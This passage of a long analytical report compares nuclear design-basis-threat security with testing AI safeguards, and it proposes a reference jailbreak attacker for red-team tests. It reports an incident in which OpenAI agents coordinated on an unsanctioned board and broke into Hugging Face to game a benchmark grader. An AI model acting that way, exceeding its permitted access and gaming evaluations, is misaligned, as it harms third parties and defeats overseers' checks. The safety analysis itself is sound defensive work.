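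- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models from different companies made forecasting errors with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. Choosing varied models is still an uncertain remedy. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Variety can also reduce accuracy. The mixture of leading and weaker models that Hossain and colleagues tested did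 not always produce the most accurate vote.

These results make the last row of the table, where half the risk is common to all models, more plausible than the assumption that their flaws are unrelated, but they don't show that half is the right share. Most of the studies measured wrong answers to questions or faults in programs, and models that make the same mistakes in law or maths may still differ in which bypasses work on them. A company that wants to use several models as protection should test them together on the same cases, as it would its safeguards.

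### Agents that communicate

Deployments can also fail together because they influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the break-in.

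About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one set of weights. The internal model's high share may reflect a tendency in its weights, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI launched. If 95% of all the agents launched were copies of the internal model, those copies would have been no more likely to join than the others.

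The agents were also given tasks from the same benchmark, whose developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. They worked on the false assumption that an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers, and most of those that joined the break-in did so to get information about that grader. A different model given the same impossible tasks might have behaved the same way.

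The timing suggests that the break-in spread through communication. Shortly before it spread, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent posted a confirmed result, the share rose to over 90% within hours. Agents also assigned each other work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

Some similar behaviour arose without copying. Agents had started another message board about five hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The same or similar models in the same situation had the same ideas, and the main board then let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others.

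METR can't say how much each cause contributed. Its data cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of isolated agents given the same tasks. The investigators also relied on AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, and they expect some errors remain. A controlled experiment could separate the causes. It would give the same tasks to copies of one model and to a mixture of models, each with and without a way to communicate, and then repeat all four versions with solvable tasks.

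The distinction changes the calculation. In the central example, the shared flaw left the average at 100 failures a year, but communication can raise the average. If each failure leads to r further failures on average, and r is less than 1, then

expected total = initial failures / (1 − r)

If each failure causes an average of r further failures, 100 initial failures lead to an expected total of 200 when r is 0.5 and 1,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until no susceptible deployments remain or someone intervenes. Cutting off communication reduces r but leaves any flaw in the weights in place. Using a different model might remove the flaw, but agents could still pass on a discovery that works for all of them.

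### Simultaneous losses and insurance

Insurers have to plan for bad years as well as the average. If each failure in the central example cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $100 million a year with or without the shared flaw. If the failures were independent, $130 million would cover almost any year. With the shared flaw, an insurer would need about $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. An insurer that charged $100 million a year and saved all of it would take 100 years to build up that amount, and couldn't pay in full if the bad year came sooner.

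In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty agent, but not a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, the insurer WR Berkley proposed excluding all claims resulting from any use of AI.

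Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, similarly warned in a 2026 white paper that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The company later told Global Reinsurance that current tests of AI models don't assess whether failures would be correlated across insured businesses.

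These warnings are weak evidence about how often such losses will occur. Kalinich also co-wrote a report on AI liability. AIUC, a company involved in that report, has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist AI cover, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report's figure of trillions of dollars in wider economic costs is a scenario rather than a forecast.

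A November 2025 outage at a major technology provider caused simultaneous losses estimated at $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The insurer Munich Re cited the outage as evidence that relying on a few shared providers is dangerous. This supports including a shared supplier in the risk model, but an outage is different from a flaw in an AI model's weights, so its cost can't be used to estimate the cost of a bypass.

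CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government cover catastrophic, correlated AI losses beyond what private insurers can bear, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. Whoever provides the cover will need more than benchmark scores. A company could report how many deployments run each model version, how long a fix takes to reach half of them and then nearly all of them, and how many test cases defeat every model it uses.

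## How nuclear security uses a design basis threat

Every estimate for the invented AI service has needed a number of attempts per year. Nuclear regulators use such a frequency for accidents but largely do without one for deliberate attacks. Instead, a government writes a design basis threat (DBT), which describes an attacker, and asks whether a site's protection would defeat that attacker.

One reason is that there have been too few armed assaults on nuclear plants to give a useful rate. Even a longer record wouldn't be enough, because attackers respond to defences. The fixed attack probabilities in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment were contentious for the same reason. A DBT is also more useful to the people who build the defences, because an engineer can work out how thick to make a wall from the size of the bomb but not from a yearly probability of attack.

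### From threat assessment to a written attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on setting a design basis threat in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (Nuclear Security Series No. 10-G, Rev. 1, 2021). The process starts with a threat assessment, in which intelligence services, police and regulators pool what they know about the motives, intentions and capabilities of people who might attack a nuclear site. Officials then decide which of those capabilities a site must be able to defeat. This is partly a policy decision, because it divides responsibility for the threat between the operator and the state.

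In the United States, 10 CFR 73.1 sets out one DBT for sabotage that could release radiation and another for the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. The public text on sabotage describes a highly capable attacker.

| Element | What the public text assumes |
|---|---|
| Numbers | One or more groups, or separate individuals, who may attack through several entrances at once |
| Skills | Good training, including military skills, willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to pick the right equipment |
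| Weapons | Automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents, and bombs in land vehicles or boats |
| Insiders | Someone who passes on information, disables alarms, opens doors or joins the attack |
| Cyber means | A cyberattack |

The NRC keeps the exact number of attackers and the details of their equipment in restricted documents, because a real attacker who knew this information would know how large a force to bring.

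The operator then designs protection against the attacker described in the DBT. For a reactor, the operator identifies target sets, which are combinations of equipment and staff actions that attackers would have to disable or prevent to cause a serious release. It places sensors, barriers and armed guards to keep the attacker from disabling a complete set, and tests the arrangement with mock attacks.

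The state is responsible for defending against threats beyond the DBT. Under another US regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, reactor owners need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. When the NRC revised the DBT in 2007, it left defence against aircraft to the military and aviation security. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that the NRC has never required plants to defend themselves against jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has pressed for stronger reactor security for decades.

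### Calculating whether the protection would work

Security engineers usually summarise a site's protection in one formula:

effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means that guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then stop them.

Suppose attackers at an invented nuclear plant need 12 minutes to get from the fence to their target, and guards need 5 minutes to get into position after an alarm. An alarm is only useful if it comes in the first 7 minutes. A perfect sensor on the last door, which the attackers reach with 2 minutes to go, adds nothing to the probability of interruption. If the earlier sensors raise an alarm in time with probability 0.9, and the guards then win with probability 0.85, the effectiveness is

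0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765

The attackers succeed with the remaining probability, 0.235.

This is a two-step event tree, so the second probability must be conditional on the first. The plant needs the probability that its guards win *given* that they arrived in time, under the conditions in which they would really arrive. Suppose the alarm comes early in 60% of attacks, and the guards then win 95% of the time. In another 30% it comes just in time, and guards who are still running to their positions win only 65% of the time. Together these give

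0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.765

which matches the first calculation, because 0.85 is the average over attacks in which the guards arrive in time. But if the plant measured its guards only in drills that began with an early alarm, it would enter 0.95 and get an effectiveness of 0.855. The attackers' chance of success would appear to be 0.145 instead of 0.235.

A shared cause can do more damage because it can lower both probabilities at once. Suppose the invented plant uses one radio network to pass on alarms and to direct the guards. If attackers jam it, the probability of interruption falls to 0.5 and the probability of neutralisation to 0.4, so the effectiveness, which is their product, falls to 0.20. An analyst who corrected only the probability of interruption would get 0.425. The insider in the DBT is also a shared cause, since the same employee could disable an alarm and tell the attackers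 where the guards will be.

A design basis threat (DBT) removes one source of correlation by holding the attacker's skill constant, so the analyst can estimate every probability for the same attacker. In the AI service's tree, a more skilled user was more likely to beat every safeguard, so the safeguards tended to fail together. Even with a DBT, shared equipment, bad weather, tired guards and insiders can still cause correlated failures.

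The attacker can still choose a route. If security on a second route into the invented plant is only 0.6 effective, the analyst should report 0.6 for the plant rather than an average of the two routes, because a well-informed attacker would take the weaker one.

The DBT removes the first number in the tree, the frequency of attacks. If attacks on the invented plant came once a century, an effectiveness of 0.765 would mean one successful attack about every 430 years. If they came once in 10,000 years, it would mean one about every 43,000 years. An analyst can compare two fences that cost the same without knowing which frequency is right. The frequency does matter when deciding whether to buy a fence at all, and the DBT doesn't provide it.

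### Force-on-force exercises

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach a plant's vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. Lyman calls this "a sophisticated version of laser tag". The attackers win if they simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor core.

The NRC has run such exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Lyman recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants, and the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of them, or 47%. The owners had strengthened their security beforehand, so the plants might have done worse against an attack without warning. Lyman says that the industry responded by pressing the NRC to close the programme, which the NRC did that summer, and that the programme was still in disarray when al Qaeda attacked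 in September 2001. The NRC later began holding exercises every three years instead of every eight.

The 47% figure shows that a plant could operate under the NRC's rules with protection that failed against the kind of attacker it was supposed to defeat. Multiplying probabilities on paper would not have revealed this. The figure doesn't mean that 47% of real attacks would have succeeded, because real attackers may know less than the mock team or choose a worse plan.

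Exercises are too rare to measure one plant's effectiveness precisely. A plant with a true effectiveness of 0.5 would win a single exercise half the time and two independent ones a quarter of the time. The invented plant, at 0.765, would win two out of two 59% of the time. A plant would have to win ten in a row to show with 95% confidence that its effectiveness is above 0.74. At one exercise every three years, that would take nearly three decades, and the guards and probably the threat would have changed by then. Exercises are therefore more useful for finding a particular weakness, such as a gate that guards can't reach in time, than for estimating a branch probability.

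### The 2011 review of nuclear weapons sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration guards US nuclear weapons and the material in them. Congress once had it seek advice from the National Academies on whether a more quantitative approach, using PRA and other risk methods, would help. Security costs had risen steeply after 2001, but earlier reviews had found that security at the agency's sites was neither resilient nor adaptive.

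The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using PRA to design security for the weapons sites "at this time", mainly because nobody had a comprehensive analytical basis for listing the strategies an attacker might use or for estimating how likely each was to succeed. The difficulty of estimating success also applies to the effectiveness formula. A DBT spares the analyst from estimating how often attacks happen, but the analyst must still estimate the 0.9 and 0.85, which are probabilities of success against a thinking opponent.

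The committee was not against analysis. It recommended some of the tools that PRA uses, as a structured way to find vulnerabilities and to compare uses of a limited budget. It also named three shortcomings in the existing system:

- the interactions and dependencies among security countermeasures;
- the interactions with outside organisations that would help to prepare for an attack or respond to one;
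- the attack scenarios that the sites used to design, update and test their security.

The first is the same problem as safeguards that miss the same cases, and it arose in a field that had already given up estimating how often attacks would happen. The public version of the report contains no examples because the committee judged its detailed findings too sensitive to publish. The committee's remedy was a "total systems approach", in which a site studies its protections together instead of one at a time.

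The committee wanted the scenarios to cover a wider range of attackers' aims, capabilities and tactics. It recommended that sites add creative ways of generating scenarios to their existing vulnerability assessments. It also told sites to track what information an attacker could obtain about them, which is useful for anyone who has to guess which route an attacker will pick.

The committee said that no risk method can determine how much the security programme should cost. The government has to decide how much risk to accept, partly on non-technical grounds.

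### Criticisms of a fixed threat

Operators have to pay for the defenses a DBT requires, and critics suspect that regulators set the DBT with cost in mind. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its DBT after the 2001 attacks. NRC staff had dropped or softened some proposed changes, including certain weapons, after the industry objected. The auditors said this created the appearance that the NRC had considered what plants could afford to defend against, not only what terrorists could do. NRC officials replied that staff had altered the proposals because of further analysis of intelligence. Lyman says that in the years since, the industry has fought stronger requirements because of their cost and that the NRC has undone some of them under pressure.

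Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the important details are secret. The DBT needs some limit, because regulators can't ask a private company to repel an army. That limit does more harm if people mistake it for a finding about terrorists. A regulator can reduce that risk by recording what the threat assessment found separately from what officials left out of the DBT and why.

A real attacker may also be stronger than the DBT or different from it. Before the September 2001 attacks, security planners worried most about vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults, but the attackers used airliners. Lyman reports that, according to the 9/11 Commission, al Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York and decided against it partly because it wrongly believed that the airspace was defended.

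Regulators reply that the state covers threats beyond the DBT. That works only if the state has made plans with the site, and the National Research Council found coordination with outside organisations inadequate even at nuclear weapons sites. A DBT also encourages people to stop testing once a site passes. Suppose the invented plant scores 0.765 against the number of attackers in its DBT. With two more attackers, its score might fall to 0.70 or to 0.20. An exercise with a stronger attacker than the rules require would show how far it falls.

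Finally, a written description of the threat can become outdated. The NRC's security requirements for moderate quantities of nuclear material, known as Category II, date from 1979. Studies after the 2001 attacks identified new vulnerabilities, and the NRC ordered extra measures at fuel facilities that held material in the other two categories. It made arrangements with the few research and other non-power reactors that held Category II material, but it didn't develop measures specific to that category. It proposed such measures only in June 2026 (NRC, 2026).

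Regulators can act between revisions of the DBT, as the NRC did with its orders after 2001. The NRC later raised the assumed size of the attacking force. The IAEA tells governments to review their threat assessments and DBTs regularly. But a review takes time, and operators then need more time to build what it requires.

### The NRC's changes to exercises in 2026

On 3 April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to change how the agency inspects security. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new programme keeps the same goals with about half the resources. By 2028 the NRC will stop leading force-on-force exercises, and plant owners will run them while NRC staff observe. Nuclear News reports that staff had recommended two exercises, but they will observe one under the approved plan.

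Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency will still pick the target inside the plant. Owners will have a say in the planning, including how the attackers break in. Groom argued that this adds realism because owners know their plants best. The NRC says it will keep the right to review and approve scenarios.

Groom has a point, since an attacker with an insider's knowledge is a harder test. But the people who designed the defence will now help design the attack, so they may overlook the same weakness in both. They also have a reason to prefer an attack they can beat. The NRC's approval guards against these problems only if its reviewers can think of attacks that the owners didn't.

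The NRC will also stop labelling the outcome of an exercise "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Groom expects both sides to learn more if they worry less about who won. That may be so, but without the labels it will be harder to calculate a failure rate like the 47% of 1998, which is some of the best public evidence on whether the DBT method works.

### The proposed security rule of June 2026

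On 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision of its security rules, in response to an executive order from President Trump telling it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The DBT in 10 CFR 73.1 would remain the standard for reactors, but the NRC would change what reactor operators must prevent an attacker from achieving and how much of the protection the rules prescribe.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
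|---|---|---|
| What a reactor's protection must prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | A release of radiation above set dose limits |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the site's strategy needs, with the option of using police or other forces from outside |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
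| Required confidence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Stores of spent fuel outside an operating reactor's protected area, under a general licence | Must protect against the DBT | May switch to rules that don't require this |

Plants would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC says the change from "high" to "reasonable" assurance alters only the wording, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice. The commissioners added that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

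The NRC's new approach, which it calls risk-informed, still doesn't estimate how often attacks happen. Risk here mostly means the size of the consequences. Owners who choose the new approach would look for "achievable target sets", which meet three conditions. The attacker in the DBT must be able to disable them. Their loss must lead irreversibly to a release that exceeds the dose limits. And plant staff must be unable to repair the situation after the attackers can no longer interfere and before the release passes those limits.

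If a reactor has no achievable target sets even without guards, alarms or operator action, its owner would be exempt from most of the physical protection rule. If it has none only because of such measures, the owner would have to make sure they work when needed. Otherwise, the full rule would apply.

This test accounts well for one way that repairs depend on the attack. An operator who can restart a pump within ten minutes on an ordinary day may be unable to reach it during a gunfight, and the definition counts repairs only once the attackers can't interfere. The analysis still has to consider what else the attack has changed by then, such as whether the operator is injured or the tools are missing.

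#### The objections

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) opposes most of the proposal. It objects that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that causes severe damage and a larger release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The new limit would allow a larger release. The dose limit in the NRC's licensing rules for existing reactors is 25 rem at set distances from the plant, while the NRC estimates that nobody at the Three Mile Island site boundary could have received more than 0.1 rem. The NRC responds that existing reactors could meet the new objective by preventing core damage, as they do now. That is true, but the rule would no longer require them to prevent it.

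The group also objects to relying on local police, who have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to fight a well-armed group. At the invented plant, attackers need 12 minutes. If police take 20, they arrive too late even when the alarm is raised at the fence, so the probability of interruption in the effectiveness formula is zero, however well the police would fight. Barriers would have to delay the attackers by more than 8 extra minutes. Some new reactor designs may manage that, or may need no quick response at all. The NRC expects its alternatives to suit mainly these designs, and an owner who wanted to rely entirely on outside forces would first need the Commission's approval.

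Lyman, speaking for the group, said that the rule's clear objective is to save owners money. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs, and nearly all of that goes to the industry. Security wouldn't necessarily get worse, because some of the old requirements may have achieved little. A minimum lighting level, for instance, may be pointless at a site with good thermal cameras. The NRC's announcement of the proposal (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the new ones would not compromise security.

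Mock attacks on plants that had adopted the new arrangements would be the strongest evidence for that promise, so it is unfortunate that the NRC is handing over the exercises at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists does welcome one part of the proposal, the stronger protection for Category II material. That category includes a more enriched fuel that many experimental small reactors would use, and which the group says could help terrorists build a weapon.

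#### Whether the rule is final

The public originally had until 27 July to comment, but the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), released on 17 July, extended the deadline. The rule was still not final in late October, judging by Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, who described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the executive order. The NRC planned to publish the final security rule on 23 November 2026. It may not have met that date, so anyone who wants to cite these provisions as law should first look for the final text, which may differ from the proposal.

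## Setting a reference attacker for AI misuse

AI developers already name the kinds of attacker they worry about, but seldom describe them in enough detail to test against. A reference attacker would serve the same purpose for the invented AI service as a DBT does for a reactor. It would specify the attacker's time, number of accounts and knowledge, so that testers could act as that attacker and the service could pass or fail.

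### The attackers that developers name today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes attackers mainly by their resources. The weakest are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next class is teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, who want to make a new one. Once models can automate AI research, the policy also covers users backed by the most powerful states and Anthropic's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic expects to keep protecting against the weakest class but gives no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". Its standards for the stronger classes are recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to meet alone.

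The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also starts with novices. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background make a known threat. The "Critical" level concerns experts who want to make a new one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, criticizes OpenAI for mostly listing principles in its security appendix and for not discussing what level of assurance would be enough. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* considers attackers with low to medium resources who want weapons of mass destruction.

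For theft of a model's weights, developers often borrow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts cyberattacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC):

- OC1: attempts by amateurs
- OC2: opportunistic attempts by professionals
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of them

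RAND pairs each attacker level with a security level that should stop most attacks at that level. Anthropic recommends roughly security level 4 even for models that could automate AI research, which would not cover a leading state's top-priority operations. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, RAND thinks robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. The scale also doesn't cover jailbreaks. Someone who only types prompts needs no access to the company's network, so a reference attacker for misuse has to be defined in other units, such as hours and accounts.

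Anthropic is unusually open about which attackers its safeguards aren't meant to stop. It designed the security part of ASL-3, its present set of protections against weapons misuse, to stop attackers who don't work for a state. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The second argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, since one theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy.

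Governments have left most of these choices to the companies. Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls on developers who sign it to model systemic risks. They build scenarios for each risk and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words. They must also write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Security Goal is the closest of these arrangements to a DBT, but the developer writes it. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own research body, still listed shared threat models as possible future work.

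### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

| | Nuclear site | AI model service |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the attacker | The state | Mostly the developer |
| What is secret | The attackers' exact numbers and equipment, and the site's defences | Details of the safeguards; governments also hold intelligence that developers lack |
| How people test the protection | Mock armed attacks, a few a year at most | Red teams, bounties and automated attacks, at any time |
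| How fast the attacker changes | Usually over years | Within days, if someone publishes a bypass |
| How many targets share a weakness | One site, or a few of similar design | Every deployment with the same model and safeguards |
| Who answers for stronger attackers | The state | Nobody has clear responsibility |

Guards at a nuclear plant rarely have to choose between missing attackers and turning away innocent people, because almost anyone who climbs the fence at night is an intruder. An AI service does face that trade-off, because it is open to strangers all day. Suppose the invented service has a million users, 200 of whom try to misuse it in a year, and the account screening stops 160 of them. If the screening also wrongly stops 1% of the other users, it turns away about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than 2% of the people it stops are attackers. The company will be tempted to loosen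 the screening, which raises the miss rate.

The model may also make its attackers more capable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes a 2025 meeting where nuclear security experts and AI developers discussed how AI could help someone attack a nuclear site. Participants expected it to help most with choosing a target and planning, because a model can combine scattered public documents that are too long and technical for most people to use. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older tools can sift data too. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that a static checklist can't keep up with changing models, even at a guarded site.

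For an AI service, the same effect changes the last branch of the event tree. If the invented company's next model raises the chance that a successful attempt leads to harm from 0.05 to 0.1, expected harm doubles, even though the safeguards work as well as before. A better model may also attract stronger attackers. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it put the model below its threshold for novel weapons. People with money and expertise then have more reason to attack the safeguards than when they could learn nothing from the model.

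The comparison fits released weights worst, because the service's safeguards don't go with them. Case Lackner and Kara point out that an attacker can easily disable any safeguards built into the model. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need an account, so a limit of 50 accounts is irrelevant. To test such a model, a company would have to give testers the weights and let them retrain it. If the testers can remove its refusals in an afternoon, the company can't rely on later safeguards and has to decide before release whether the model's abilities are acceptable for anyone to have.

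Finally, a reactor's owner can say that the state is responsible for attackers beyond the DBT. Case Lackner and Kara want AI developers and the nuclear sector to share responsibility for attacks on nuclear sites, but they expect the nuclear sector to bear most of it, partly because developers can't control models once they are released. A plant's guards at least know what they are protecting, whereas someone who gets help with a chemical weapon might use it anywhere, so no particular guard is in place to stop them.

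### A reference attacker for the invented service

The hypothetical company could describe its reference attacker in half a page. All the figures are invented, and they are choices about what the service must withstand, not findings about real attackers.

| Item | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Goal | One complete answer to any request on a list of dangerous requests |
| Effort | 100 hours of work by people experienced in jailbreaking |
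| Time | Two weeks from first attempt to last |
| Accounts | 50, old or new |
| Tools | Any public tool, including other AI models, and $5,000 for computing |
| Knowledge | Everything public, including published jailbreaks, but no code or classifier scores |
| Inside help | None from employees; contractors who use the model count as outsiders |
| Routes | Every product that reaches the model, including the batch service |

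The budget for tools matters because an expert can leave automated attacks running overnight. Without a limit, "100 hours" could mean 100 hours of typing or 100 hours of directing a thousand AI agents.

The entry about contractors covers a gap that has occurred in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's weapons classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them couldn't have screened out even the weakest class of weapons attacker that Anthropic plans for. A company that classed such people as "insiders" and excluded insiders would never test that route.

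#### The test and the pass criterion

The company hires ten teams from different firms and gives each the resources in the table. All safeguards and bans stay in force, and the staff who handle alerts don't know which accounts belong to testers. The teams don't share findings until the end. Outside specialists write the list of requests and judge whether each answer is complete. The service passes if no team succeeds.

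The current service would almost certainly fail. In the company's earlier test, five of ten testers got through with only 40 hours and 20 accounts each. The company therefore has to strengthen the service to pass, however often it believes people attack.

A pass, meaning that all ten teams fail, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each team had a 5% chance of success, the service would pass 60% of the time, and at 20% it would still pass about one time in nine. After ten failures, the company can say with 95% confidence only that each team's chance of success is below 26%. These figures assume that the teams' results are independent. If the teams all start with the same published tricks, their results are probably correlated, and ten failures are even weaker evidence.

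#### When to revise it

A change to the model or a safeguard calls for a new test against the same attacker. The company should revise the attacker itself when the description no longer fits the people it is supposed to represent:

- It catches a real user who exceeds a limit, for example by running 80 accounts.
- A new tool lets testers do in ten hours what used to take 100.
- A new model offers help that better-funded attackers would want.
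- Six months have passed since the last review.

Reports of real misuse can show that a limit set for the reference attacker is too low, but not that it is high enough, because they cover only people who got caught. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse.

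A company that writes its own reference attacker can also weaken it when a test goes badly, as critics have long suspected the NRC of doing with the DBT. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading AI company to rewrite a threshold that its model has crossed if the crossing seems harmless. Zvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much higher bar for loosening them, particularly when a decision is pending. The invented company could require an outside body to approve any weakening of its reference attacker, and could refuse to consider one after a failed test until it passes again.

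### What the reference attacker replaces in the event tree

One test of the whole service replaces the three miss rates and every assumption about how they overlap. The company no longer needs φ or a beta factor for this attacker, because a prompt that defeats two safeguards at once counts as a success. It also doesn't have to guess which route attackers prefer, since the teams choose their own. It can pass or fail the service without knowing how many attempts to expect.

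It does need that number for a yearly estimate:

harmful events a year = (attempts within the limits) × (their chance of success) × (chance of harm) + the same product for attempts beyond the limits

Suppose all 200 attempts a year stay within the limits. After a clean pass, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.26, so the harm could be as high as 200 × 0.26 × 0.05 = 2.6 events a year. That is more than the 1.7 the company estimated from its earlier testers, before it improved anything. The figure is higher because ten trials are too few to support a low number, not because the service has become more dangerous. The company would need 29 teams without a success to lower the upper bound to one event a year, and about 1,500 teams, or 150,000 expert hours, to lower it to the 0.02 in its original tree.

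The number of attempts beyond the limits is even harder to estimate, because the test leaves them out. Suppose 4 of the 200 attempts a year come from stronger attackers, who always get through and then cause harm with probability 0.2. They add 0.8 events a year. One such attempt a year would add 0.2, and 20 would add 4. The company cannot measure the number of these attempts by attacking its own service, so it has to estimate it from intelligence, records and expert judgement, and the estimate will have a wide range.

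The two groups also affect each other. If a stronger attacker finds a bypass and posts it online, the reference attacker has it too, and the service then fails its own standard. Adding the two products leaves out this effect, so the total must also include the harm from shared bypasses.

### Probability estimates, a fixed attacker, or both

The case for relying on probability estimates is that regulators must eventually decide whether the expected harm is tolerable, and they can use the estimates to do so directly. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible arrangement, in which developers model the harm from an AI system and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. Estimates can also include attackers of every strength. But the estimate for the invented service rose from 0.02 to 1.7 events a year as its assumptions improved, and a company that wants to release a model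 can usually find a defensible assumption that puts its estimate under the limit.

Results from a fixed attacker are harder to dispute, because either someone got the answer or no one did. Similarly, inspectors in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certify that a submarine will stay watertight only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Touzet and colleagues report that the programme excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. But a company that uses only a fixed attacker has no reason to consider stronger ones, and no way to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on the classifier or on faster patching.

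Touzet and colleagues favour combining firm requirements with probabilistic assessment, as they found all five fields they surveyed do: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens, and its makers estimate the probabilities of other hazards. Banks estimate their likely losses and must also show that they could survive a specified hypothetical severe recession.

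The mix is less even than that summary suggests. Submarine engineers use probabilities mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries. In cybersecurity, the survey's main example of a firm method is a system for scoring the severity of known flaws, which doesn't guarantee anything. The survey describes what these industries do but doesn't test whether mixing the two methods made them safer, so it is decent evidence that the methods can work side by side but weaker evidence that AI needs both.

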